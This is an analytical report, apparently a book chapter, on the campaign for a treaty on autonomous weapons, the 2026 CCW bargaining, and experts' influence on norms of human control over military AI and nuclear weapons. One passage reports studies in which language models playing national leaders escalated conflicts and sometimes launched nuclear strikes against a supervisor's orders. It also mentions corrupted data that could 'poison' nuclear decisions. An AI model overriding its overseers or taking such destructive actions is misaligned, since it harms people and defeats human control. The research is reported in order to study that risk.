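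By the following year the weapons had changed little, but the NGOs' circumstances were different. American drone strikes had made unmanned aircraft front-page news. The cluster munitions treaty had come into force in 2010, so experienced campaigners had some time to spare. Two of them, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, had set up a small British NGO called Article 36, which called for a ban in early 2012. Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign, was urging colleagues to act, including her husband, Stephen Goose, head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch.

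This fits Carpenter's account well, but that may be weak evidence, since the leaders of any successful campaign will turn out to have known each other. The better evidence is that ICRAC made much the same case for three years with very little effect. If Carpenter is right, the amount of campaigning on a problem is a poor guide to how serious it is. Software that suggests targets for an officer to approve has attracted much less organised campaigning than weapons that attack on their own, and that may reflect what a few organisations chose to work on in 2012.

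### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 also supplied the campaign's most successful phrase, "meaningful human control". The British government had said its weapons would always be under human control. In a paper of April 2013, Article 36 asked what kind of control this meant, and proposed that the law require meaningful human control over each individual attack.

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was there to exclude empty forms of control. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls the weapon in a sense, but knows nothing about what it will hit. In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that meaningful control also requires predictable and reliable technology, and accurate information for the user about the target, the weapon and the surroundings. The user must also have enough time to judge and intervene,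 and somebody must be accountable for the result.

Diplomats quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". At the first CCW meeting in 2014, some delegations found it a useful way to approach the subject, while others wanted to study it further. In 2018, five years after the phrase appeared in an NGO's briefing paper, Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets.

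The phrase "meaningful human control" appealed partly because it avoided the question of how to define an autonomous weapon, on which governments had made little progress. Governments would also find it hard to oppose in public. But the phrase left a lot open, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed out in a 2015 primer for an American think tank. Soldiers have long used weapons they can't steer or recall once fired, so a strict reading of "control" might rule out weapons that nobody had thought objectionable.

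The United States made a similar objection in a 2018 working paper. It argued that the main concern is whether a weapon carries out the commander's intention, and that more manual control doesn't always help. A homing missile that flies itself to the right ship may do what the commander wanted better than a shell aimed by hand. For this reason, American officials have preferred to talk about human "judgment".

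The expert group's draft text refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes the campaigners' noun, "control", but not their adjective, "meaningful". The new adjective makes sense because a ship's missile defences on the open sea need less supervision than a drone over a town, but it could also let each army decide for itself what its context requires. Supporters of a treaty still use the original wording. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, did so at an event in New York in September 2026 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

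### Does the landmine model fit?

Many of the campaign's founders had campaigned against landmines or cluster munitions, and they used the same methods again. They sought a ban on a category of weapon, stressed the danger to civilians and looked for a group of friendly governments. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that this was a mistake. Sauer is a member of ICRAC, so the criticism came from a supporter of regulation.

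Their main point is that autonomy is a function, whereas a landmine is an object that an inspector can recognise. A drone looks the same whether its software lets it attack on its own or makes it wait for a pilot's order. Many existing systems also have some autonomy, including missile defences that most governments intend to keep. It is therefore unclear which weapons a ban on "killer robots" would cover, and opponents have been able to argue about definitions for years.

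Rosert and Sauer also doubt the legal argument at the centre of *Losing Humanity*. If the objection is that machines can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, it weakens as the machines improve, and a government can promise to wait until they are good enough. Rosert and Sauer would rest the case more on human dignity, because on this view letting a machine decide to kill a person would be wrong even if the machine never made a mistake. They also recommend that a treaty set out a positive duty to keep humans in control of the use of force, which doesn't depend on defining a type of weapon.

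Campaigners have answered mostly through their proposals. In 2019 Stop Killer Robots published elements for a treaty that began with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control, which is close to what Rosert and Sauer wanted. It also proposed a ban on inherently unacceptable systems, such as those that target people, and rules for the others. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic then argued in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) that every part of such a treaty had a model in existing law. On this view, campaigners can borrow legal tools from several treaties without assuming that autonomous weapons are like mines.

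That answer works well for drafting but less well for military value, which Rosert and Sauer also thought set these weapons apart. Most armies could fight without mines. In Ukraine, jamming regularly cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is much more useful. Løvold noted reports in 2026 of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons there. Campaigners may now be able to point to victims, which they couldn't do in 2012, but there are victims because armies have found the weapons useful.

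### The General Assembly votes

Campaigners and sympathetic governments turned to the UN General Assembly in 2023, after the CCW had produced little beyond a list of guiding principles in 2019. Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons in its First Committee every autumn since.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on the views of states and others |
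| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Two days of informal consultations in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the draft elements, with a view to future negotiation |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to negotiations in the CCW |

The full Assembly adopted the first three resolutions, one each December, with 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour. Support has barely moved, but keeping more than 150 votes is an achievement because the states asked for more each time. In 2023 they asked for a report. In 2026 they called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as quoted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

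The opposition has changed more. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025 and 2026. Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel cast the other four votes against in October 2026. This left campaigners in a much worse position than in 2023, when Russia and India were the only leading military powers in the CCW to vote no.

The wording also made it fairly easy to vote yes, because an "instrument" need not be a treaty and the resolution left the matter with the CCW, where every party would still have a veto.

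### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners use several totals for state support, which measure different things. Two come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm, which reviews what governments say in meetings. It found that 130 states had at some point expressed general support for a legally binding instrument. By 4 September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. A few of the 76 had never explicitly backed a binding rule.

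The smaller number had grown quickly from 46 at the end of 2025. Brazil had organised a joint statement that 47 countries eventually supported, and the African parties to the CCW had made one as a group.

Many of these supporters say little in the talks, though. Automated Decision Research recorded 49 countries speaking in March 2026, for themselves or for a group. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 favoured a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Signing a joint statement adds a government to the total, but answering each proposed deletion has more effect on the text.

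The deletions came in the expert group's last week. The United States and Russia proposed late changes to a draft that most countries supported, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had also formally asked at least six governments for their backing, which one diplomat took as an encouraging sign that the Americans still wanted some kind of agreement. The group adopted a weakened report on 4 September.

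Over the next two months, supporters of a treaty tried to raise expectations. Six governments, the Red Cross and campaigners sponsored a forum in New York, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, an American NGO concerned with the dangers of AI, was one of the sponsors.

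In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a proposal for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. The proposal contained no specific prohibitions and relied on the expert group's work for the substance.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, proposed a slower version, in which delegates would negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and finish a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline. It said in advance that a mandate that aimed for anything less than a protocol, or specified no outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

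### The bargaining of 16 to 21 November 2026

The conference opened on a Monday with the dispute over observers. By Tuesday, delegations were setting out their positions on Schialer's proposal. Pakistan called the choice a "defining decision" for the convention's credibility. A clear majority backed the 2028 protocol, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

At the mid-point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on its side. Its announcement was headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist, a legal news service, described the states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The difference matters because a government that is only open to a treaty can accept a different outcome. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's report on the outcome, *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026), mentions the seven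 sponsors and "several dozen" other supporters of strict regulation, which makes the same majority look rather small.

Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the text then changed. The newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so its judgements need some caution, but it is specific about the successive wordings.

| When | The mandate under discussion |
| --- | --- |
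| Early in the week | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every key term in brackets and weaker alternatives beside it |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
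| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark words in a diplomatic draft that somebody has not accepted. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". Delegates had also begun to argue about what the future document would do. Under the wording that emerged, it would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary", so a government could have accepted the wording while believing that no new rules were necessary.

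On Friday night the states that wanted a treaty made most of the concessions. Under the CCW a protocol is a binding agreement, whereas an instrument could be a declaration or a code of conduct. When these states gave up the word "protocol", they lost the guarantee that the talks would aim for a binding agreement. They then tried to keep a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, so that the document would at least have to forbid something. Russia reportedly objected to that reference and to the word "negotiate", and both were out of the text by 3:30.

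The loss of "negotiate" was probably the least important of these changes, though press reports made a lot of it. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a resolution, sponsored by Russia itself, that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later states adopted a binding treaty. Unlike the Geneva mandate, however, that one specified what the committee had to produce. The Geneva group must decide everything by consensus, so it can't easily restore what was taken out.

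The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and will then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, Jurist reports. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, thought the outcome merely put the problem off for two more years, and the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

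The Swiss have a point, because the 2023 mandate called for a set of elements of an instrument, while the new one calls for the instrument itself and sets an end date. Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, which is slightly overstated for the United States. Before the conference, according to a Kommersant report citing Reuters, the United States wanted a five-year mandate for a non-binding agreement. It got a two-year mandate that leaves a protocol possible. It gave up very little, since it can still block a protocol in 2028, but the campaign's supporters were not the only ones to make concessions.

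### What Russia and the United States say

Russia says that existing international law is enough and that it would be premature to restrict or prohibit autonomous weapons further. Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy head of department at the foreign ministry, set out this position on the opening day, according to RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026), a Russian state media report. Russia wanted the expert group to continue, under a "balanced" mandate that reflected every party's position.

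A month earlier the ministry had said more bluntly that it did not support the efforts of "radically minded states" to obtain an immediate ban, according to Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026). In a 2024 working paper that Jurist cites, Russia also argued that the talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The American reasoning overlaps with this. The United States says humanitarian law already provides a framework for the conduct of war, and it would prefer something like guidelines to a treaty. India and Turkey have taken a similar position, according to Le Poidevin. On the eve of the conference, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) listed Israel with the United States and Russia among those who consider existing law sufficient. In earlier papers, the United States also argued that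 autonomy could spare civilians by making weapons more accurate, and that a ban might prevent this benefit.

These arguments have merit. A commander who sent an autonomous weapon into a crowded market would already be breaking the law, and voluntary guidelines are easier to revise than a treaty when technology changes quickly. But the existing rules contain no standard for how much a person must know or decide before a machine attacks, a question governments have discussed since 2014. If the law were clear on this, writing down what it requires should have been fairly easy, yet Russia and the United States deleted attempts to do so in September.

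Russia's argument about timing has also shifted. In 2017 it told the expert group that the main problem was the lack of working examples of such weapons. By 2026 armies were using weapons with at least some of these functions in Ukraine, and Russia still thought it was too early. Most activists' explanation is that both governments are developing AI weapons and want to avoid restrictions on them. This is hard to prove from public statements, but it explains the shift better than the legal argument does.

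### Which forum should campaigners use next?

Campaigners could stay in the CCW until 2028. The main military powers are there and have at least agreed to help write something. A protocol would bind states that matter, but any of them can weaken the text during the drafting, insist at the end that it be non-binding, or refuse to adopt it. The CCW's parties last agreed on a protocol in 2003. The choice is particularly difficult for Stop Killer Robots, because it had told governments to reject this kind of mandate. Attending every session for two more years would lend the talks some credibility, but staying away would leave the governments that want prohibitions with less help in arguing for them.

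The General Assembly appeals to a campaign with 163 votes behind it because it can convene a treaty conference by majority, as it did for the nuclear ban, and because all 193 UN members could take part, including the many that have never joined the CCW. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had already recommended looking outside the CCW in 2022, either to the Assembly or to an independent process.

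But those 163 states voted to send the matter to the CCW. Some did so because they want the military powers involved, and they might well abstain on a resolution to open talks without those powers. Only 113 states voted to open the nuclear ban talks in 2016. A similar number would be enough to open talks on autonomous weapons, but that majority would be much smaller than the one campaigners now quote.

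A separate process is the boldest choice, and the Norwegian Red Cross was already urging it before the conference began. A few governments would invite willing states, set their own rules and write a strong text within a year or two, as Canada and its partners did on landmines. The seven states behind the October proposal are natural hosts. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico were all leading sponsors of the nuclear ban talks, and Belgium was the first country to outlaw both landmines and cluster munitions. Belgium is also in NATO. No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban, so Belgium's involvement suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons could win more support within the alliance.

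Such a treaty would still start without the United States, Russia and Israel, and probably without India. Five countries near Russia have already left the landmine treaty, and governments now buying drones to deter Russia would be hard to recruit. The new treaty could restrain its members, complicate joint operations and arms sales, and give lawyers and investors a standard to cite, but it would do little in the near future to protect people within range of Russian drones.

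The best route depends on what campaigners want the treaty to do. A separate process is more likely to produce a clear rule, but the CCW is the only one of the three routes in which the states with the most advanced weapons have agreed to work on a text. Campaigners could put off the choice by taking part in the CCW talks in 2027 and asking friendly governments to prepare a General Assembly resolution for that autumn, to be used if the draft still contains no prohibitions. Armies will keep buying these weapons during the delay, and campaigners are losing an ally in António Guterres, who set 2026 as the deadline for an agreement and leaves office as Secretary-General at the end of that year. But a vote on the resolution would show how many governments would negotiate without the United States and Russia, which none of the campaign's counts measure.

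## What have academics and scientists contributed to norms on military AI and nuclear risk?

A few academics began the campaign against autonomous weapons, but most scholars who study military AI don't campaign. They write papers, sit on panels, advise ministries and meet their counterparts from rival countries. Governments have come closest to their advice on nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Britain and France have all said that humans should control the decision to use them, though it is much harder to show that scholars brought this about.

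### Does military AI have an epistemic community?

*Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, sets out the standard account of how experts influence governments. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, ways of deciding who is right, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Governments turn to these experts when they face a new problem and aren't sure where their interests lie. If the experts agree, they can tell a minister what the country stands to lose. Some then take jobs in the ministry, where their advice becomes routine.

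Haas had seen this happen around the Mediterranean in the 1970s and 1980s. Algeria, for example, was wary of limits on industrial pollution until marine scientists gained influence in its government. In the same journal issue, Emanuel Adler described American strategists who argued from the late 1950s that two enemies could both be safer if they limited certain weapons. Some joined the Kennedy administration, and others made the case to Soviet scientists at Pugwash and similar meetings. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Adler argued that the strategists had changed how each government saw its own interests.

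Specialists in military AI don't fully meet Haas's definition, though they come closest on values. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, found strong opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons but much less to work on military logistics. Specialists disagree more about what the weapons would do. At the CCW's first meeting on the subject, in 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. Noel Sharkey, also a roboticist, thought machines could not make the necessary judgements.

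Academics and scientists also have no agreed way of settling technical disputes, such as whether limits on computing power would make military AI safer. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that computing power may be a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this. If it is, inspectors could measure computing power. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, think it is a poor guide. They point out that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware, so a limit aimed at the largest systems would miss them.

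Gupta and Reddie also complain that American policy has never settled what "AI weaponization" means. Their proposed definition includes any system able to "create an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which seems to cover much ordinary military software. If specialists can't agree on what they are trying to prevent, a government can usually find one who supports its existing policy.

Chesterman describes separate expert communities for civilian, military and advanced AI. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which first met in July 2026, will do little to connect them because the General Assembly restricted its work to non-military uses. Military AI therefore has no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments an agreed summary of the evidence.

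### Who appoints the experts?

Despite its name, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts consists mostly of diplomats, with some lawyers and military officers, all chosen by their governments. Outside specialists appear when the chair invites them to brief the meeting, as at the early sessions, which had panels on technology, law and military use. Delegates can ignore what they hear. A chair who wants a balanced panel will tend to invite people who disagree, which is fair to the governments but also shows them that the experts are divided.

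The UN Secretary-General appoints both the director of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and the advisory board that acts as its trustees. The director hires the researchers. Diplomats are the main users of their work, especially diplomats from small missions that can't spare anyone to work on machine learning. UNIDIR depends on voluntary contributions, which gives it a reason to be careful about criticising donors but also keeps it close to what delegations want to know.

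The Dutch government started the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain after the first REAIM summit in 2023, and a think tank in The Hague runs its secretariat. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chairs the commission, whose members include scholars, former officials and people from industry. *Responsible by Design*, its September 2025 report, argued that armies should build legal and ethical limits into a system from the start and keep checking them throughout its use. The report's obvious audience was the REAIM governments, which had sponsored the commission, so when they repeat its ideas it is difficult to tell whether the experts persuaded them or were chosen because they already agreed with them.

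The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war has a stronger claim to independence. In late 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to appoint 21 scientists, and he named them in July 2025. They are studying what a nuclear war would do to climate, farming, health and economies, and will report to the Assembly in 2027. The last comparable UN study dates from 1988. Britain, France and Russia voted against the panel, and Britain said it didn't need a panel to know that nuclear war would be devastating. States that support the nuclear ban treaty will use the report. Nuclear-armed states may not, but the models of smoke and crop failure would be useful to any government that wants to know how a nuclear war between other countries would affect its own.

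### Why specialists worry about AI in nuclear command

Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an AI system would leave room for the kind of disobedience Stanislav Petrov showed in September 1983. Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way, one after another, and Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Petrov may not have prevented a war single-handedly, because other people would have had to act before the Soviet Union fired anything.

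Scholars have studied the problem in some detail since about 2018. That year Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research organisation, warned in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that AI could be dangerous even if it had no role in launch orders. For instance, if AI helped one country track another's mobile missiles, the second country might feel pressure to fire them before it lost them. SIPRI then held workshops with experts from several nuclear-armed countries, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

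Later experiments tested language models. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated at the start, some suddenly. Peaceful moves were more common overall, but most models occasionally chose violence, and in rare cases nuclear weapons. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. The models in both studies are now old. No government is known to have put one in charge of a nuclear force, so the results are more relevant to a leader who asks a model for advice.

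According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, former military officials are among those who warn that false or corrupted data could "poison" a nuclear decision. A president might then decide freely, with full human control, but base the decision on a fabricated attack.

It matters whether a rule covers only the decision to fire or also the systems that inform it. The two are hard to separate. The United States has been building Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a network that uses AI to sort information from every branch of its forces, and Fujimoto and Benz note plans to link nuclear command and communications to it. A program designed to help an air force commander could then affect what information a president sees.

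### How the norm of human control developed

The clearest link from experts to policy is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up in 2018. Its 15 members, most of them chosen by members of Congress, came from technology companies, universities and government. In its final report in March 2021, the commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The commission disagreed with campaigners by opposing a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but its view on nuclear weapons was much the same as theirs.

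In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States told the NPT review conference that they would keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They described this as long-standing policy, and the commission had also called it existing policy, so the restraint can't be credited to the experts. The experts had recommended stating the policy publicly and asking others to do the same.

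In February 2023 the United States included the promise in a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted many countries to endorse, but it had removed the passage by November. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had written about AI and nuclear stability, ran the Pentagon office for emerging technology policy at the time. His career fits Haas's account of experts moving into government, but it also shows that experts in office have to make concessions in negotiations, as other officials do.

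American and Chinese specialists also met in track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival states, often held with their governments' knowledge. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began one in October 2019. John Allen, a retired general, led the American side, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. Allen and Fu wrote in 2020 that their groups had discussed targets that AI weapons should not attack and the need for human supervision. Participants later drew up a glossary of AI terms in both languages, which is useful because negotiators who use "control" in different senses can sign the same text and later disagree about what it means.

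US and Chinese officials held their own talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that China had resisted saying this publicly. A month before the meeting, the Biden administration had issued a memorandum forbidding the use of AI to bypass launch procedures.

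Neither the United States nor China was about to give AI control over its nuclear weapons, according to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who called human control "a good place to start" in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Biden and Xi gave up nothing they wanted by agreeing to this, but they made it a little harder for a successor to change course quietly and found one nuclear subject that China was willing to discuss.

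### The General Assembly vote

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the official record of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution, printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.

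Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against the nuclear resolution, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States voted no. On the same day, a resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, so the nuclear subject evidently reduced support somewhat.

The resolution that governments refused to endorse in New York goes further than what they had promised in the Lima statement. It covers whole systems, including communications, while Lima covered only the decision to use the weapons. It also opens by reaffirming that total elimination is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, which nuclear powers rarely like to see in a text on another subject. And a government that accepts a "demand" from the Assembly invites questions about how it is complying,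 on a subject it keeps secret.

RSIS still sees value in the resolution as a platform for regular discussion. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more doubtful and finds the resolution limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. Both can be right. States without nuclear weapons now have an agreed text to cite, but they can't inspect anything, and most of the nuclear-armed states that could answer their questions voted against the resolution.

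### What happened in 2026

In May, shortly before Donald Trump and Xi were due to meet, Chinese analysts hoping for more progress told the South China Morning Post that the two might set up channels to deal with the risks of military AI and might discuss the 2024 understanding in more detail. In September Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which an American and a Chinese author each set out steps the two countries could take. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reported expert proposals for a red line around nuclear systems, human control of serious cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

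Late that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement resembles what experts had asked for, but their September proposals could as easily have followed official thinking as led it. Analysts had been expecting such a channel since May, and governments have set up hotlines after crises since the 1960s.

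Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On the 20th, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports him saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", a much narrower limit. A drone that selects and attacks a single truck would violate the first version but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a commitment to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

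In Shenzhen, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the statement but said much more than rhetoric was needed.

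| Date | Who made the statement | What humans should control | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | France, UK, US | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Paper for the NPT review conference |
| November 2024 | US, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' understanding |
| December 2025 | 118 UN members, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | General Assembly resolution |
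| November 2026 | US, China | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" | Bessent's oral account |

None of these is a treaty, and none provides for verification. A university project launched in November 2026 responds to this gap. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch missiles by themselves, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The project's researchers want to find proposals that Beijing and Washington might both accept. They are relatively hopeful, because worry about AI has kept some talks going while ordinary nuclear arms control has broken down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

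### How much of this can the experts claim?

The American commission of 2021 is the best-documented case of influence. It publicly recommended specific action to its own government, which followed the recommendation in 2022 and 2024. Even in this case, officials may have been planning to do so anyway, and the commission was itself partly a state body.

The evidence for track-two talks is weaker. It shows that people who had discussed human control for years knew officials on both sides, and that the leaders eventually adopted a sentence resembling their advice. Organisers have a reason to call this a success, since their future funding may depend on it. But the talks are useful because they are confidential, so even talks that persuaded a Chinese general would leave little evidence for outsiders to find. Matthew Evangelista could show what Soviet scientists had told their leaders only because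 archives opened decades later.

If the archives are open by 2050, I expect them to support a more modest claim, that experts helped governments see human control as something they wanted from each other. Fujimoto and Benz argue well that a country may distrust its enemy's generals and still prefer them to a machine that nobody can reason with, so each side gains if the other keeps people in charge. This is the sort of argument Haas had in mind, because it doesn't depend on any government being generous. It is harder to apply to drones, where an army may gain a great deal from letting the machine decide.

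### Open letters and the KAIST boycott

More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers, along with many other people, eventually signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute released the letter in July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories argued that such weapons would be cheap and easy to copy, and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. They also worried that the weapons would turn the public against the whole field of AI.

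The letter got a lot of press coverage and gave campaigners an answer to the charge that only people ignorant of the technology wanted a ban, but it is hard to connect to any decision. The CCW's parties had already been discussing the subject for over a year when it appeared, and they set up the expert group at the end of 2016 without adopting the letter's demand. Governments could presumably see that the signatories gave up very little by signing.

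In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a centre for defence AI with Hanwha Systems, part of a group that made cluster munitions. On 4 April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would not visit the university, host its staff or work with them until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They received a reply within a day.

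KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, promptly said that the university had no intention of developing autonomous weapons and would do no research "counter to human dignity". Walsh called off the boycott a few days later. The centre stayed open, and its projects included decision support for commanders, navigation for large unmanned submarines and object tracking, all of which could be useful in an autonomous weapon.

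The boycott obtained a public promise on the exact point it had raised. Shin said that KAIST had never planned such weapons. If so, the boycott changed no research, but outsiders were given no way to check. It still achieved more than most open letters, probably because it had one named target that depended on foreign colleagues for its reputation and could easily satisfy them. A weapons laboratory that does secret work and publishes little would be much less vulnerable to a boycott.

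### Should researchers refuse military work or take part in it?

Two papers from 2026 give nearly opposite advice. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving universities a formal veto. A committee would review military grants, partnerships and licences, and could block the use or transfer of research if it found a credible risk of, for example, a breach of international law. People exposed to the weapons or surveillance would be full voting members. The system would include appeals and protect staff who refuse military work. The veto would not cover inquiry or publication.

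The paper argues that ethics statements let everyone express concern without giving anyone the authority to stop anything. It also argues that competition discourages restraint, because a university that turns down military money loses it to one that doesn't. A small mathematical model illustrates both points. With its default settings, a chain of six people or offices enforces only about 13% of the responsibility that one body with a veto would, and universities left to themselves choose about 15% of the maximum restraint. A veto raises the first figure to 100% and the second to whatever level the rule sets, but the model assumes that a veto works, so these results aren't evidence that a real one would.

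Competition is also a bigger problem for Sahoo and colleagues' proposal than they acknowledge. If one university adopts a veto, its rivals can still take the contract. They suggest that funders and conferences could impose similar conditions on everyone, which would help, but a defence ministry is the funder least likely to agree.

Some universities have rules or policies that limit military research. MIT and Stanford keep classified research off campus, partly because of student protests during the Vietnam War. Around 70 German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. In 2017 the Science Council of Japan told universities to review military-funded proposals, and the number of universities applying to the defence ministry's research fund fell from 58 in 2015 to 12 in 2018. These rules can be fragile. Bavaria banned civil clauses by law in 2024, as Germany rearmed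 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Japanese applications have since recovered.

Defence funding makes it difficult for academics to refuse military work. The Pentagon's research agency paid for much of the early work on AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The Defense Department still provides roughly a seventh of the federal money that American universities spend on research, and a larger share in engineering and computer science. A department that depends on this money may never have to suppress an opinion, because it can hire people whose interests fit the available grants. But defence funding hasn't stopped academics from criticising weapons, and much of it supports basic research with no particular weapon in view.

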